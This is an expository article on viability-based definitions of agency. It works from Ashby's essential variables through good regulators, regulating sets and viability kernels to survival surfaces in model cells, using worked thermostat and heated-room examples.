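# Viability-Based Definitions of Agency in Coupled Agent-Environment Systems

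## What is a viability-based definition of agency?

Under a viability-based definition of agency, an agent succeeds for as long as certain conditions hold in its body, its surroundings or both, and fails when they cease to hold. A mammal's body temperature can vary a little without harm, but the animal dies if the temperature leaves a certain range. The idea grew out of physiology and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. It now has a mathematical form general enough to cover thermostats, robots and living cells. A more familiar approach, common in economics, describes an agent by a quantity it tries to maximize. A viability-based definition instead specifies a region of acceptable conditions that the agent must stay within, with no quantity to maximize.

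### States, trajectories and coupled systems

The mathematics begins with the state of a system, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) defined in *Design for a Brain* as the set of numerical values that the system's variables have at a given instant. In one of his examples, the state of a grandfather clock consists of six values, including the angle of the pendulum (4 degrees to one side), the height of the driving weight (52 cm), and the position of the minute hand (42.8 minutes).

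An observer has to choose which variables to track, because any real object has endlessly many. Someone timing a pendulum will ignore the chemical composition of the bob, the age of its alloy and (Ashby's example) its degree of bacterial contamination. For most purposes, the chosen variables have to be enough to determine what happens next. A pendulum's angle together with the speed and direction of its swing is enough, but the angle alone is not, because a bob at 4 degrees may be rising or falling.

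The state space of a system is the set of all the states it can be in. If the system has two variables, its state space can be drawn as a graph with one variable on each axis. Each state is a point, and as the system changes, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. Ashby, for example, plotted haemoglobin concentration against body weight for dogs that had lost a great deal of blood and then lived on a standard diet, and the weekly measurements traced curves. A state space with six variables can't be drawn this way, but the mathematics is the same. A dynamical system is a state space together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one, so the starting state and the rule determine the whole trajectory.

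An agent's own state rarely determines what it does next, because its surroundings keep affecting it. Ashby describes a bird chasing a butterfly. Each movement of the bird changes what the butterfly sees, which changes how the butterfly flies, which in turn changes what the bird sees. The state of one animal alone doesn't determine either animal's path. A coupled system therefore treats agent and environment as a single dynamical system, whose state is a pair consisting of the agent's state and the environment's state.

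*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the coupling in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. Given that action and its own current state, the environment moves to a new state and produces a sensor value. The sensor value and the agent's old state then determine the agent's new state. The agent and environment affect each other only through these actions and sensor values, which form the interface. "Action" and "sensor" are only labels here for how each part of the system affects the other, and they don't imply a mind.

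The pair needs to be treated as one system because, as Ashby pointed out, two systems that are stable separately may form an unstable whole when joined, and two unstable ones may form a stable whole. In a gas-heated bath with a thermostat, for example, heat changes the size of a capsule, the capsule moves a lever, the lever moves a gas tap, the tap alters the flow of gas, the flow alters the flame, and the flame heats the capsule. Reversing any one link makes the device drive the temperature away from where it should be, so an engineer who knows the direction of only five of the six links cannot tell whether the temperature will stay steady.

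### A region as a goal

The description so far gives a dynamical system's trajectories but no basis for calling any of them a success or a failure. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) note that one can describe a bacterium as failing to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to speak of a planet failing to follow its orbit. Describing failure requires a standard, which the viability-based proposal adds as a set of states.

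Virgo and colleagues use the example of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The good set contains every joint state of thermostat and room in which the temperature lies in that range, and success means never leaving it. If the heater comes on when the room cools to 20 °C and goes off when it warms to 24 °C, the temperature rises and falls all day without settling, but the thermostat is still completely successful. By this criterion, 21 °C and 24 °C are equally good, and a thermostat that lets the room reach 25.5 °C has failed as fully as one that lets it reach 40 °C.

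A setpoint, by contrast, is a single target value, such as 22 °C, that a controller tries to reach and hold. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A good set has no single target state and does not rank the states inside it.

Whether the system stays in the good set also depends on its starting state. If the room begins at 19.1 °C with a window open, the temperature may drop below 19 °C before the heater has any effect, even if the thermostat works well. Virgo and colleagues therefore count an agent as a good regulator if the coupled system remains in the good set forever from at least some starting states.

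### From the internal milieu to the coupled system

The French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote in 1878 that the fixity of the *milieu intérieur*, or internal environment, is the condition of free and independent life. He meant the fluids, chiefly plasma and lymph, that bathe the tissues and shield them from the world outside. Bernard thought that the conditions of life vary with the surroundings in plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates, while birds and mammals hold them steady and so can carry on in winter much as in summer. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, argue that by "fixity" Bernard meant something looser than a single constant value. Bernard described the quantity of oxygen in the blood as only "more or less constant", and the purpose of the constancy was to maintain conditions in which the tissues could work.

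The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for this steadiness in 1926. He chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" because the states can vary somewhat. Cannon gave the normal daily range of human body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3 °C. A person can survive a fall to 24 °C but can do nothing while that cold, and a temperature that persists at 42 or 43 °C is dangerous because certain proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. These temperatures form a region of states, with a comfortable range in the middle and several grades of trouble towards the edges. A good set has a boundary but does not distinguish between those grades.

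Ashby defined survival geometrically, as a trajectory on which no essential variable leaves its limits. The essential variables are those that matter most to an animal's survival and are closely linked to one another. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he will soon be dead. The links are visible when a rat's pulse stops, because its breathing also stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. Ashby thought an experimenter could find these variables without any prior knowledge of physiology, by starting members of a species from many different states and watching which disturbances fade and which grow until the animal has become something very different. This method yields only a rough order of importance, which Ashby considered sufficient.

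Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. He rejected the suggestion that an animal behaves adaptively if it "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean whatever the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. His definition covers glands as well as muscles. Adrenaline, insulin, the kidneys and the appetite all act to keep the concentration of glucose in the blood between about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and about 0.18 per cent, above which other harm follows. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it or walk into it, but a grown cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns up or dies down. Ashby concluded that in both cases adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system, where stability means that a trajectory which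 starts in a given region never leaves it.

Ashby wanted to extend this to much, if not all, of human life, and went through the parts of a car to show how the roof, springs and brakes narrow the range of a passenger's essential variables. The car is a weaker example than the cat. Springs and brakes limit the stresses on a traveller's bones, but staying at home would limit them more, so the essential variables do not explain why the person travels.

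In Ashby's systems, the present state determines the next one. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, whose viability theory dates from 1976, dropped that restriction. In his theory, a system may evolve in several ways from the same state, because someone is controlling it or because chance plays a part. The theory's central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of controls keeps the system within its limits forever. Aubin and others have applied the theory to economics, ecology, robotics and biology.

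Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, gave the idea the form that artificial life and robotics researchers mostly know. Beer modelled agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour, and described the fit between them as a constraint that the coupled system's trajectories must satisfy. The paper uses this approach to produce walking in a legged agent and then to analyse it. In a formulation that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, Beer counts behaviour as adaptive only for as long as the trajectory stays within the viability constraint, so an animal that later dies may still have behaved adaptively before then. The 2025 definition of Virgo and colleagues is stricter in requiring that the system can remain in the good set indefinitely, but looser in that the good set need not have anything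 to do with life or death.

### Regulating the room, the body or both

*X* is the set of the agent's states, *Y* is the set of the environment's states, and *X* × *Y* is the set of all pairs with one state from each. The good set *G* is a subset of *X* × *Y*, so it can restrict the agent, the environment or the combination.

In classical control engineering, the restriction applies to the environment. For example, the room has to be between 19 and 25 °C, but the thermostat may be in any internal state. *G* then contains every pair whose second member is an acceptable state of the room.

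Organisms mostly regulate themselves, and their viability limits restrict the state of the agent but not that of the environment. Body temperature, for example, must stay within its limits whatever state the environment is in. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025) describes single cells in this way. A cell's essential variables define a viability region in which it is alive, and the limits of that region are the same for all values of its other variables, such as location. Location still matters because it affects the cell's dynamics, and in a bad spot the essential variables will drift towards the edge of the region.

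Modellers can define the limits of an organism's survival by its own state or by its environment. McShaffrey and colleagues cite a simulation in which an *E. coli* bacterium dies when a hole in its cell wall exceeds a critical size, and models in which a cell's death depends on an external factor, such as its position in a chemical gradient. A limit on the environment can therefore replace a limit on the agent if the modeller knows how the environment will affect the cell.

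Other conditions depend on the agent and environment together. In Ashby's example, an engine driver sees a red or green signal and moves an arm to close or open the throttle. The good combinations are red with closed and green with open. Neither a list of acceptable arm positions nor a list of acceptable signals can pick out those two pairs. Virgo and colleagues define the good set on joint states, which covers such cases and includes the thermostat and the warm-blooded animal as special cases.

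### Who supplies the parts

A viability-based definition of agency needs a division of the world into agent and environment, a good set, and a criterion for success, such as whether the system must stay in the good set forever or only for a lifetime. Researchers do not agree on where these come from. Virgo and colleagues assign them to an observer, who chooses what to treat as the agent, where its boundary lies, what goal to attribute to it, and how to interpret its behavior as pursuing that goal. For a robot, the good set may be part of the designer's specification, while for an animal it may be a biologist's stand-in for a hypothesis about how the species evolved.

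Ashby thought the boundary between agent and environment was largely a matter of convenience. When a mechanic with an artificial arm repairs an engine, the arm can be counted as part of the mechanic or as part of the machinery he is struggling with. But Ashby held that once the experimenter has named the species, experiment reveals the limits on its essential variables. Barandiaran and Egbert go further, arguing that an organism's standards come from its own organisation, from the processes that must continue for the organism to exist. What counts as a broken coffee machine, by contrast, depends on its designers and users.

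Virgo and colleagues allow for this view, suggesting that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists. The observer would then no longer choose the goal, but only if there were a fact about when a system has stopped existing, and in biology there is not always a clear one. McShaffrey and colleagues point to cells that persist after events biologists had considered points of no return, and to dormant organisms that revive after their metabolism has almost stopped.

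## When does an agent keep a system within its good set?

Once an observer has chosen an agent, an environment and a good set, whether the agent succeeds is a purely mathematical question. Virgo and colleagues write the agent and the environment as two machines, join them into one dynamical system, and look for a subset of the good set that this system never leaves. A very small thermostat can show each step.

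The room's temperature is a whole number from 18 to 24 °C. In each time step, the temperature rises by one degree if the heater is on and falls by one degree if it is off, but it never goes above 24 or below 18. A sensor then reads the new temperature. The thermostat switches the heater on at a reading of 20 or below, switches it off at 22 or above, and leaves it as it was at 21. The thermostat succeeds if it keeps the room between 20 and 22 °C.

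### The agent and the environment as machines

The agent is a Moore machine, a kind of automaton that Edward F. Moore described in 1956. It has a set of states *X*, a set of possible actions *A* and a set of possible sensor values *S*. A readout function *r*: *X* → *A* gives an action for each state, and an update function *u*: *X* × *S* → *X* gives the next state from the present state and a sensor value. The thermostat has two states, on and off. Its readout function gives the action "heat" for on and "don't heat" for off, and its update function is the switching rule.

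The thermostat needs a state because at 21 °C the reading alone doesn't determine whether the heater should be on. That also depends on whether the room has been warming or cooling. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, describe a similar thermostat with a target of 20 °C, which heats the room to 22 before switching off and lets it cool to 18 before switching on again. Engineers call this hysteresis. Without it, the heater would turn on and off rapidly whenever the room was close to the target.

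The environment is a Mealy machine, which takes its name from George H. Mealy, another Bell Labs engineer, who described it in 1955. It has a set of states *Y* and a single evolution function *e*: *Y* × *A* → *Y* × *S*, which gives both the new state and the sensor value. If the room is at 20 °C and the heater is on, for example, *e* gives a new temperature of 21 and a reading of 21. (In two later places Virgo and colleagues print *S* and *A* the wrong way round in this function, but their definition of a Mealy machine and their formula for the coupled system both require the order given here.)

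A Moore machine's output depends only on its state at the start of a step, while a Mealy machine's output can also depend on the input it receives during that step. Lee and Seshia's example is a counter in a parking garage. When a car enters the empty garage, a Moore counter outputs 0, the number of cars before the arrival, and a Mealy counter outputs 1.

Virgo and colleagues model the agent as a Moore machine and the environment as a Mealy machine so that the agent can act, the environment can react and the agent can sense the result, all within one step. If both were Mealy machines, the action could depend on the sensor value while the sensor value depended on the action, and some steps would have no consistent outcome. The choice of which is the Moore machine has no deeper meaning, and swapping the two would require only small changes to the mathematics.

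The coupled system has the state space *X* × *Y* and the update map

*h*(*x*, *y*) = (*u*(*x*, *s*), *y*′), where (*y*′, *s*) = *e*(*y*, *r*(*x*)).

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. If the thermostat is on and the room is at 20 °C, the joint state is (on, 20). The readout *r* gives the action of heating. The environment's function *e* gives a new temperature *y*′ of 21 and a sensor value *s* of 21. At that reading, *u* leaves the thermostat on, so the next joint state is (on, 21). The system has 14 joint states, two for each of the seven temperatures, and *h* gives each one exactly one successor.

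### From good states to a regulating set

The good set *G* contains the six joint states in which the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 and the heater is on or off. Applying *h* to each gives the following results.

| Present state | New temperature | Thermostat's response | Next state | Still in *G*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (on, 20) | 21 | stays on | (on, 21) | yes |
| (on, 21) | 22 | switches off | (off, 22) | yes |
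| (off, 22) | 21 | stays off | (off, 21) | yes |
| (off, 21) | 20 | switches on | (on, 20) | yes |
| (off, 20) | 19 | switches on | (on, 19) | no |
| (on, 22) | 23 | switches off | (off, 23) | no |

The first four states form a cycle. The room warms from 20 to 22, cools back to 20, and repeats this forever. From (off, 20) and (on, 22), the temperature leaves the good range in one step.

The room is equally warm in (on, 20) and (off, 20), but only the first leads to success. In (off, 20) the heater is off at the start of the step, so the room cools to 19 before the thermostat responds. Whether the system stays in *G* therefore depends on the agent's initial state as well as the room's. The system never enters (off, 20) or (on, 22) on its own, because no joint state is followed by either one. They matter only if the system starts there or someone interferes with the switch.

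Virgo and colleagues use forward-closed sets to capture this dependence on the starting state. A set *V* of joint states is forward-closed if *h*(*v*) is in *V* for every *v* in *V*. A system that starts in *V* therefore stays in *V*, because each state's successor is also in *V*. A regulating set *R* is a non-empty, forward-closed set of joint states within *G*. The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

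All three conditions are necessary. The set of all 14 joint states is forward-closed, but it includes states outside *G*, with the room at 18 or 24 °C. *G* lies within itself but is not forward-closed, because two of its states lead out of it. The empty set is trivially forward-closed and within *G* because it has no members, so without the first condition every agent would be a good regulator. The set of four states in the cycle satisfies all three conditions, so the thermostat is a good regulator.

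This is a modest standard, because one suitable starting state is enough. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, uses a stricter condition on starting states. Whatever state the whole system starts in, it must eventually reach the target states and remain there. The thermostat meets this condition too, since each of its 14 joint states leads into the cycle within three steps. It would fail if a safety device permanently disabled the heater whenever the room reached 18 °C. A room that started at 19 °C with the heater off would then cool to 18 and stay there, but the cycle between 20 and 22 would continue, so the thermostat would still be a good regulator.

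Which condition is more suitable depends on what happens outside the good set. For a room that starts the morning at 18 °C and soon warms up, a criterion that ignores the first few minutes seems sensible. But an organism whose good set consists of the states in which it is alive dies if it leaves that set even once. If the state space includes dead states, from which nothing returns, no organism can meet the condition that every starting state must lead to success, so the weaker condition of Virgo and colleagues is more useful here.

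### Why there can be many regulating sets

The thermostat has only one regulating set when the good range is 20 to 22 °C, because a forward-closed set that contains one state of the cycle must contain the other three. If the good range is 19 to 23 °C, the thermostat has nine regulating sets. The state (on, 19) now lies within *G* and leads into the cycle, and (off, 20) leads to (on, 19). On the cold side, a regulating set can therefore include neither of these states, only (on, 19), or both. It can't include only (off, 20), because it would not be forward-closed. The warm side has the same three options, because (on, 22) leads to (off, 23), which leads into the cycle. Combining the options on the two sides gives nine sets, the largest of which has eight states.

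Regulating sets need not overlap. Suppose the thermostat has a dial with a cooler setting, which lowers both switching temperatures by one degree, and nothing in the model turns the dial. The agent's state now includes the dial's position. The system has one cycle for each setting, and both lie within *G* if the good range is 19 to 22 °C. Each cycle is then a regulating set, and they share no states because the dial's position differs.

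Their union is also a regulating set, as is any union of regulating sets. Each state in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, and its successor belongs to that same set, so the successor is also in the union. The union is also non-empty and within *G*. The union of all the regulating sets is the largest regulating set because it contains every one of them.

The largest regulating set contains exactly the starting states from which the system stays in *G* forever. Janak and Açıkmeşe (2019) sketch the proof in *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains*. If a trajectory never leaves *G*, the states along it form a forward-closed set within *G*, so they all belong to the largest such set. If a trajectory leaves *G*, its starting state can't belong to any forward-closed set within *G*.

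When the state space is finite, cycles determine whether a regulating set exists. *Covariant influences for finite discrete dynamical systems* (2021) explains that a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. The system therefore consists of cycles with branching paths that lead into them, a structure that *On the Dynamics of Linear Finite Dynamical Systems Over Galois Rings* (2026) describes as trees rooted on the cycles. So an agent in a finite system is a good regulator exactly when at least one cycle lies entirely within *G*. A state that never changes counts as a cycle of length one.

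An observer may have good reason to work with a smaller regulating set. Virgo and colleagues point out that proving a particular set is regulating can be much easier than identifying the largest one, and one such proof is enough to show that the agent is a good regulator. The choice of *R* also affects which beliefs about the environment an observer can attribute to the agent.

### Finding the largest regulating set

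For a finite system, a simple procedure finds the largest regulating set:

1. Start with all the states in *G*.
2. Delete every state whose successor lies outside the set that remains.
3. Repeat the second step until a round deletes nothing.

Any states left at the end form the largest regulating set. If none are left, the agent is not a good regulator.

For the thermostat with a good range of 20 to 22 °C, the first round deletes (off, 20) and (on, 22). Each of the other four states has a successor among those four, so the second round deletes nothing and the procedure ends.

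The procedure takes longer if the sensor reads the temperature at the start of each step instead of the end. This happens if the environment is also a Moore machine, since its output can't depend on the action the agent has just taken. The first round again deletes (off, 20) and (on, 22). The second deletes (on, 21) and (off, 21), which now lead to (on, 22) and (off, 20) because the thermostat is still responding to the old reading of 21. The third deletes (on, 20) and (off, 22), and no states are left. With this delay the temperature swings between 19 and 23 °C, so the thermostat is no longer a good regulator, even though its switching rule and heater are the same.

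If the procedure deletes a state in round *n*, the system takes *n* steps to leave *G* from that state. With the delayed sensor, for example, a room that starts in (on, 20) warms to 21, then 22, then 23, and leaves the good range on the third step. The procedure never deletes a state from which the system would stay in *G*, and when the procedure stops, every remaining state has a successor that also remains.

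The deletion loop must stop if the good set is finite, because every round that changes the set removes at least one state (proof in *Dynamical Packaging Systems*, 2026). A good set with six states therefore needs at most six rounds. Computer scientists use essentially the same loop to check whether a program can run forever without violating some condition, and the lecture slides *symbolic ctl model checking* give it in a few lines of code.

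If there are infinitely many states, the procedure may never end. Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at every step, and *G* contains the numbers from −1 to 1. The first round leaves the numbers from −½ to ½, and each further round halves the range. Only zero stays in *G* forever, but no finite number of rounds deletes everything else. As Janak and Açıkmeşe note, stopping early gives a set that is too large, and its states are guaranteed to stay in *G* only for as many steps as there were rounds.

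The deletion procedure always ends for some infinite systems. Janak and Açıkmeşe study random processes by tracking the probability of each outcome, because these probabilities follow a fixed rule even though the process is random. Their small example has three probabilities, with upper limits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Starting values of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 respect the limits, but one step later the second probability is 0.55, which is too high. One round of deletion removes all starting values that lead to a violation on the next step and leaves a forward-closed set. Janak and Açıkmeşe prove that the procedure always ends for processes of this kind if the probabilities converge to the same values from every start and those values lie strictly inside the limits.

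### Limits of the definition

The definition assumes that each joint state has exactly one successor. A draught that sometimes cools the room by an extra degree would break this assumption, unless the environment's state included whatever causes the draught. Virgo and colleagues say that the machines can be extended to random systems, but that it is not obvious how to extend their results.

The model also divides time into separate steps. If each step is an hour, a room that overheats for ten minutes between steps and then cools down can count as a complete success. The modeller has to choose steps short enough to catch the failures that matter.

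Under this definition, an agent either keeps the system in *G* forever or fails, which is awkward for biology. If *G* contains the states in which an animal is alive, and the model includes ageing, then every trajectory eventually leaves *G* and no regulating set exists. A healthy animal that lives for 80 years is then no better a regulator than one that dies within a day. Biologists can get around this in two ways, though neither is part of the definition. They can leave ageing out of the model, which is reasonable when studying how an animal keeps warm overnight. Or they can run the deletion procedure for a limited number of rounds, which gives the states from which the animal survives at least that long.

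The definition also doesn't require the agent to be responsible for the success. If mild weather kept the room between 20 and 22 °C whatever the heater did, a thermostat with a cut wire would count as a good regulator. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the two kinds of machine, their definitions treat agent and environment symmetrically. They call the agent the regulator because the observer has chosen to treat it as the part with a goal.

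Finally, the definition takes the agent's behaviour as given. Virgo and colleagues speak of a "regulation situation" rather than a regulation problem because they are not looking for a controller that would keep the system within its good set. If no regulating set exists, this particular agent fails, but another might succeed in the same environment. For example, if the good range is only 20 to 21 °C, the original thermostat fails because it doesn't switch off until the room reaches 22. A cruder thermostat that switches on at 20 and off at 21 succeeds, although its heater changes state at every step. To find out whether any agent could succeed, one has to let the actions vary freely.

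## From which states is survival possible?

Whether any agent could keep a room in its good range depends on what the heater can do to the temperature, not on one thermostat's switching rule. In the small model from the last section, no thermostat could hold the room at exactly 20 °C, because the temperature will change to 19 or 21 at the next step whether the heater is on or off.

### Invariance and viability

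Viability theory deals with questions of this kind. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 2018) defines a set of states as invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there, and viable if at least one trajectory from each of its states does. A set can be viable without being invariant when the system can go several ways from the same state. The two properties coincide when each state has only one possible future, as it does once a modeller has specified exactly how the agent behaves, so a regulating set has both.

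*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a small model of the climate and the world economy. Atmospheric carbon must stay within 345 gigatonnes of the pre-industrial level, and economic output must be at least 40 trillion dollars a year. At the usual growth rate, an economy without renewable energy settles at 350 gigatonnes above the pre-industrial level, just over the carbon limit. At half that growth rate, it settles at 175 gigatonnes, but its output is only 24 trillion dollars a year. Either policy breaks a limit if kept up permanently, but switching rapidly between them keeps the economy within both limits. Some states are therefore safe only as long as someone keeps managing the system.

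Aubin describes such choices with a differential inclusion. An ordinary differential equation, *x*′ = *f*(*x*), gives each state *x* of the whole system a single rate of change *x*′. If a controller can choose a setting *u* from some available set, the rate becomes *f*(*x*, *u*), and the possible rates at *x* form a set *F*(*x*). The differential inclusion *x*′ ∈ *F*(*x*) means that the rate at each moment may be any member of that set.

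The inclusion does not specify what sets the rate. If a controller sets it, the relevant property is viability, which requires only one harmless option. Invariance is the relevant property if the weather sets the rate, because every option then has to be harmless.

### A doomed state in the middle of the range

The viability kernel of a good set *G* is the set of states from which at least one available trajectory stays in *G* forever. It can be much smaller than *G*, because a state can be within every limit even though every available trajectory from it eventually crosses one.

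Suppose a room has underfloor heating in a thick concrete slab, which warms and cools slowly. The state consists of the temperature and the drift, which is how many degrees the temperature changed in the last step. In each step the controller can raise the drift by one, lower it by one or leave it alone, but the drift stays between −3 and +3. The temperature then changes by the new drift. The good range is 20 to 24 °C, so *G* has 35 states, with seven possible drifts for each of the five temperatures.

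Saint-Pierre's algorithm finds the kernel. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, write it for discrete time as

*K*₀ = *G*, *K*ₙ₊₁ = {*x* ∈ *K*ₙ : *F*(*x*) ∩ *K*ₙ ≠ ∅},

where *F*(*x*) is now the set of states that can follow *x*. This is the deletion procedure for regulating sets with one change. The procedure deletes a state only if all of its possible successors have gone.

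When the room is at 24 °C with a drift of +2, the controller can lower the drift only to +1, which takes the room to 25 °C, so the first round deletes this state. It deletes five others for similar reasons. The second round deletes 22 °C with a drift of +3. The smallest possible rise from there is two degrees, which leads to 24 °C with a drift of +2, a state the first round deleted. The second round also deletes the mirror image, 22 °C with a drift of −3. The third round deletes nothing, and 27 states remain.

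| Drift | Temperatures in the kernel |
|---|---|
| +3 | 20, 21 |
| +2 | 20 to 23 |
| −1, 0 or +1 | 20 to 24 |
| −2 | 21 to 24 |
| −3 | 23, 24 |

In this model, distance from the temperature limit is a poor guide to safety. A room at 22 °C is in the middle of the good range, but with a drift of +3 it will overheat in two steps whatever the controller does. A room at 24 °C is at the edge of the range, but with a drift of +1 it can stay in range forever.

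The same thing happens in the lake model that *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) uses to show how farmers and local authorities might agree on pollution limits. Phosphorus enters the lake from the farms, and the lake also recycles phosphorus it already contains, at a rate that climbs steeply once the concentration is high enough. The farmers can reduce their input only gradually. In some states the water is still clear and the farms are still profitable, but the concentration will pass its limit even if the farmers cut their input as fast as they can. Alvarez and colleagues list three options for such cases: relaxing the limits, allowing stronger measures, or altering the lake itself.

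### Choosing actions that keep options open

The regulation map assigns each state in the kernel the actions that keep the system in the kernel. For the heated room at 22 °C with no drift, all three actions qualify. At 24 °C with a drift of +1, only lowering the drift qualifies.

At 21 °C with a drift of +2, the controller may lower the drift or leave it alone but must not raise it. Raising it to +3 would take the room to 24 °C, which is still in the good range, but overheating would then be inevitable. A controller that checked only whether the next temperature was in the good range could make this mistake.

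Alvarez and colleagues cite Aubin's result that a viable set becomes invariant once the controller uses only actions from such a map. In the heated room, every trajectory that starts in the kernel stays in range, whichever of the map's actions the controller picks.

The result assumes that the controller can tell which state the system is in. At 24 °C, the controller must lower a drift of +1 but raise a drift of −3. An agent that senses only temperature and always starts in the same internal state will fail in one of these cases. The kernel is therefore an upper bound on what a particular agent can achieve. Every agent fails if the kernel is empty. If it is non-empty and the system is finite and deterministic, some agent succeeds from at least one starting state, because it can repeat a suitable sequence of actions without sensing anything.

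A controller may also need to reach a particular set of states, called a target. Kittel and colleagues define the capture basin of a target as the states from which some trajectory reaches it in finite time, with or without requiring the trajectory to stay within the limits. If the target is 22 °C with no drift, the controller can reach it from all 27 states in the kernel without leaving the good range. From 22 °C with a drift of +3, the room peaks at 25 °C and then comes back. That state belongs to the capture basin only if a brief excess is acceptable. It probably is for a room, but not for an organism that dies at 25 °C.

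### The tangency condition

Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that in continuous time, where there is no next state to check, it is enough to check the direction of motion at each point. Aubin notes that mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the following twenty years.

Nagumo's condition uses the contingent cone *T*_G(*x*), the set of directions in which a point can move from *x* and, to first order, stay in *G*. More exactly, a direction *v* belongs to the cone if, for some sequence of step lengths *h* shrinking to zero, the distance from *x* + *hv* to *G* shrinks faster than *h*. At an interior point the cone contains every direction, so the condition restricts motion only at the boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, the cone contains the directions that point into *G* or are tangent to the boundary.

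For a closed set *G* and a continuous *f*, a trajectory can stay in *G* for at least a short time from each of its states exactly when

*f*(*x*) ∈ *T*_G(*x*) for every *x* in *G*.

If *f* also grows no faster than linearly with the size of *x*, the trajectory can stay in *G* forever. Aubin's proof adapts Euler's method, which approximates a curve by short straight steps. After each step, the proof moves the result to the nearest point in *G*. As the steps shrink, the corrections become negligible and the limit is a true trajectory that never leaves *G*.

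When several rates are available, viability requires *F*(*x*) ∩ *T*_G(*x*) ≠ ∅, meaning that at least one available direction is safe. If *F* varies smoothly enough, invariance corresponds to *F*(*x*) ⊂ *T*_G(*x*), meaning that every available direction is safe. The appendix to *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* gives conditions on *F* under which most results of viability theory hold. One condition is that the set of available rates at each state is convex. The climate example shows why convexity matters. Switching rapidly between its two growth policies has nearly the same effect as an intermediate growth rate, even though neither policy has that rate.

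The condition applies to the kernel as well as to *G*. A good set usually does not satisfy it somewhere along its edge, and the kernel is the largest closed subset of the good set that satisfies it everywhere.

### Death as an event at the boundary

The kernel contains the states from which some behaviour would allow survival. A biologist modelling a particular cell, with its chemistry already specified, instead needs to know from which starting states that cell will survive. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) presents a method for finding the surfaces that divide a viability region according to what eventually happens to the organism.

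McShaffrey and Beer model death as an event. While the organism lives, its state changes continuously inside the viability region. It dies when its state is on the viability boundary and moving outwards, and the model then removes the organism's variables and leaves only the environment's. The organism survives if its state touches the boundary and turns back. They also distinguish death from dying, which takes time and happens while the organism is still inside the region.

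A state is asymptotically viable if an organism starting there never dies, and transiently viable if it eventually does. The set of asymptotically viable states is the continuous counterpart of the largest regulating set.

Modellers often judge whether a system survives by the location of its attractor, a state or cycle to which nearby trajectories converge. McShaffrey and colleagues describe two cases in which this works. If every direction of motion along the viability boundary points inwards, an attractor inside means survival, as when *E. coli* regulates its metabolism in favourable surroundings. If the only attractor lies outside, no starting state allows survival. In their example, yeast given glucose but no other nutrients for growth rapidly produces reactive oxygen species that kill it. The attractor's location is not enough to determine survival when the attractor lies inside the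 boundary but some trajectories cross the boundary on their way to it.

Three kinds of surface, or manifold, handle this case and its complications:

- A mortality manifold usually separates survival from death. McShaffrey and Beer find the points where the motion runs exactly along the viability boundary, keep those from which the organism goes on to survive, and follow their trajectories backwards in time. Trajectories on one side of the resulting surface cross the boundary, while those on the other side just miss it.
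- An ordering manifold separates causes of death. It consists of the trajectories that reach a corner of the viability boundary and break two limits at once. On either side, one of the limits goes first.
- A collapse manifold appears when there are several organisms. It separates states according to what happens to the survivors after one of them dies.

Another kind of surface, already familiar, is made up of the trajectories that lead into a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others. This surface often separates the states that go to one attractor from those that go elsewhere.

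### A cell that bursts on the way to safety

McShaffrey and Beer first apply the method to a cell with two molecules, each of which catalyses the production of the other. With their parameter values, the concentrations *M*₁ and *M*₂ obey

*M*₁′ = 1.12 *M*₂³ / (64 + *M*₂³) − 0.05 *M*₁

*M*₂′ = 0.24 *M*₁³ / (64 + *M*₁³) − 0.05 *M*₂.

The first term in each equation is production, which levels off when the catalyst is plentiful, and the second is decay. The cell can make *M*₁ faster because the food for it is more abundant. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, or if their sum exceeds 20, because it then takes in too much water and bursts. These limits make the viability region a triangle.

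The system has a stable equilibrium at (13.811, 4.686), where the sum is about 18.5, and a saddle at (4.008, 2.407). A cell that starts at (3, 2) has too little of each molecule to sustain production of the other, so both decline until one falls below 0.1. The trajectories that lead into the saddle separate cells like this from those with enough to recover.

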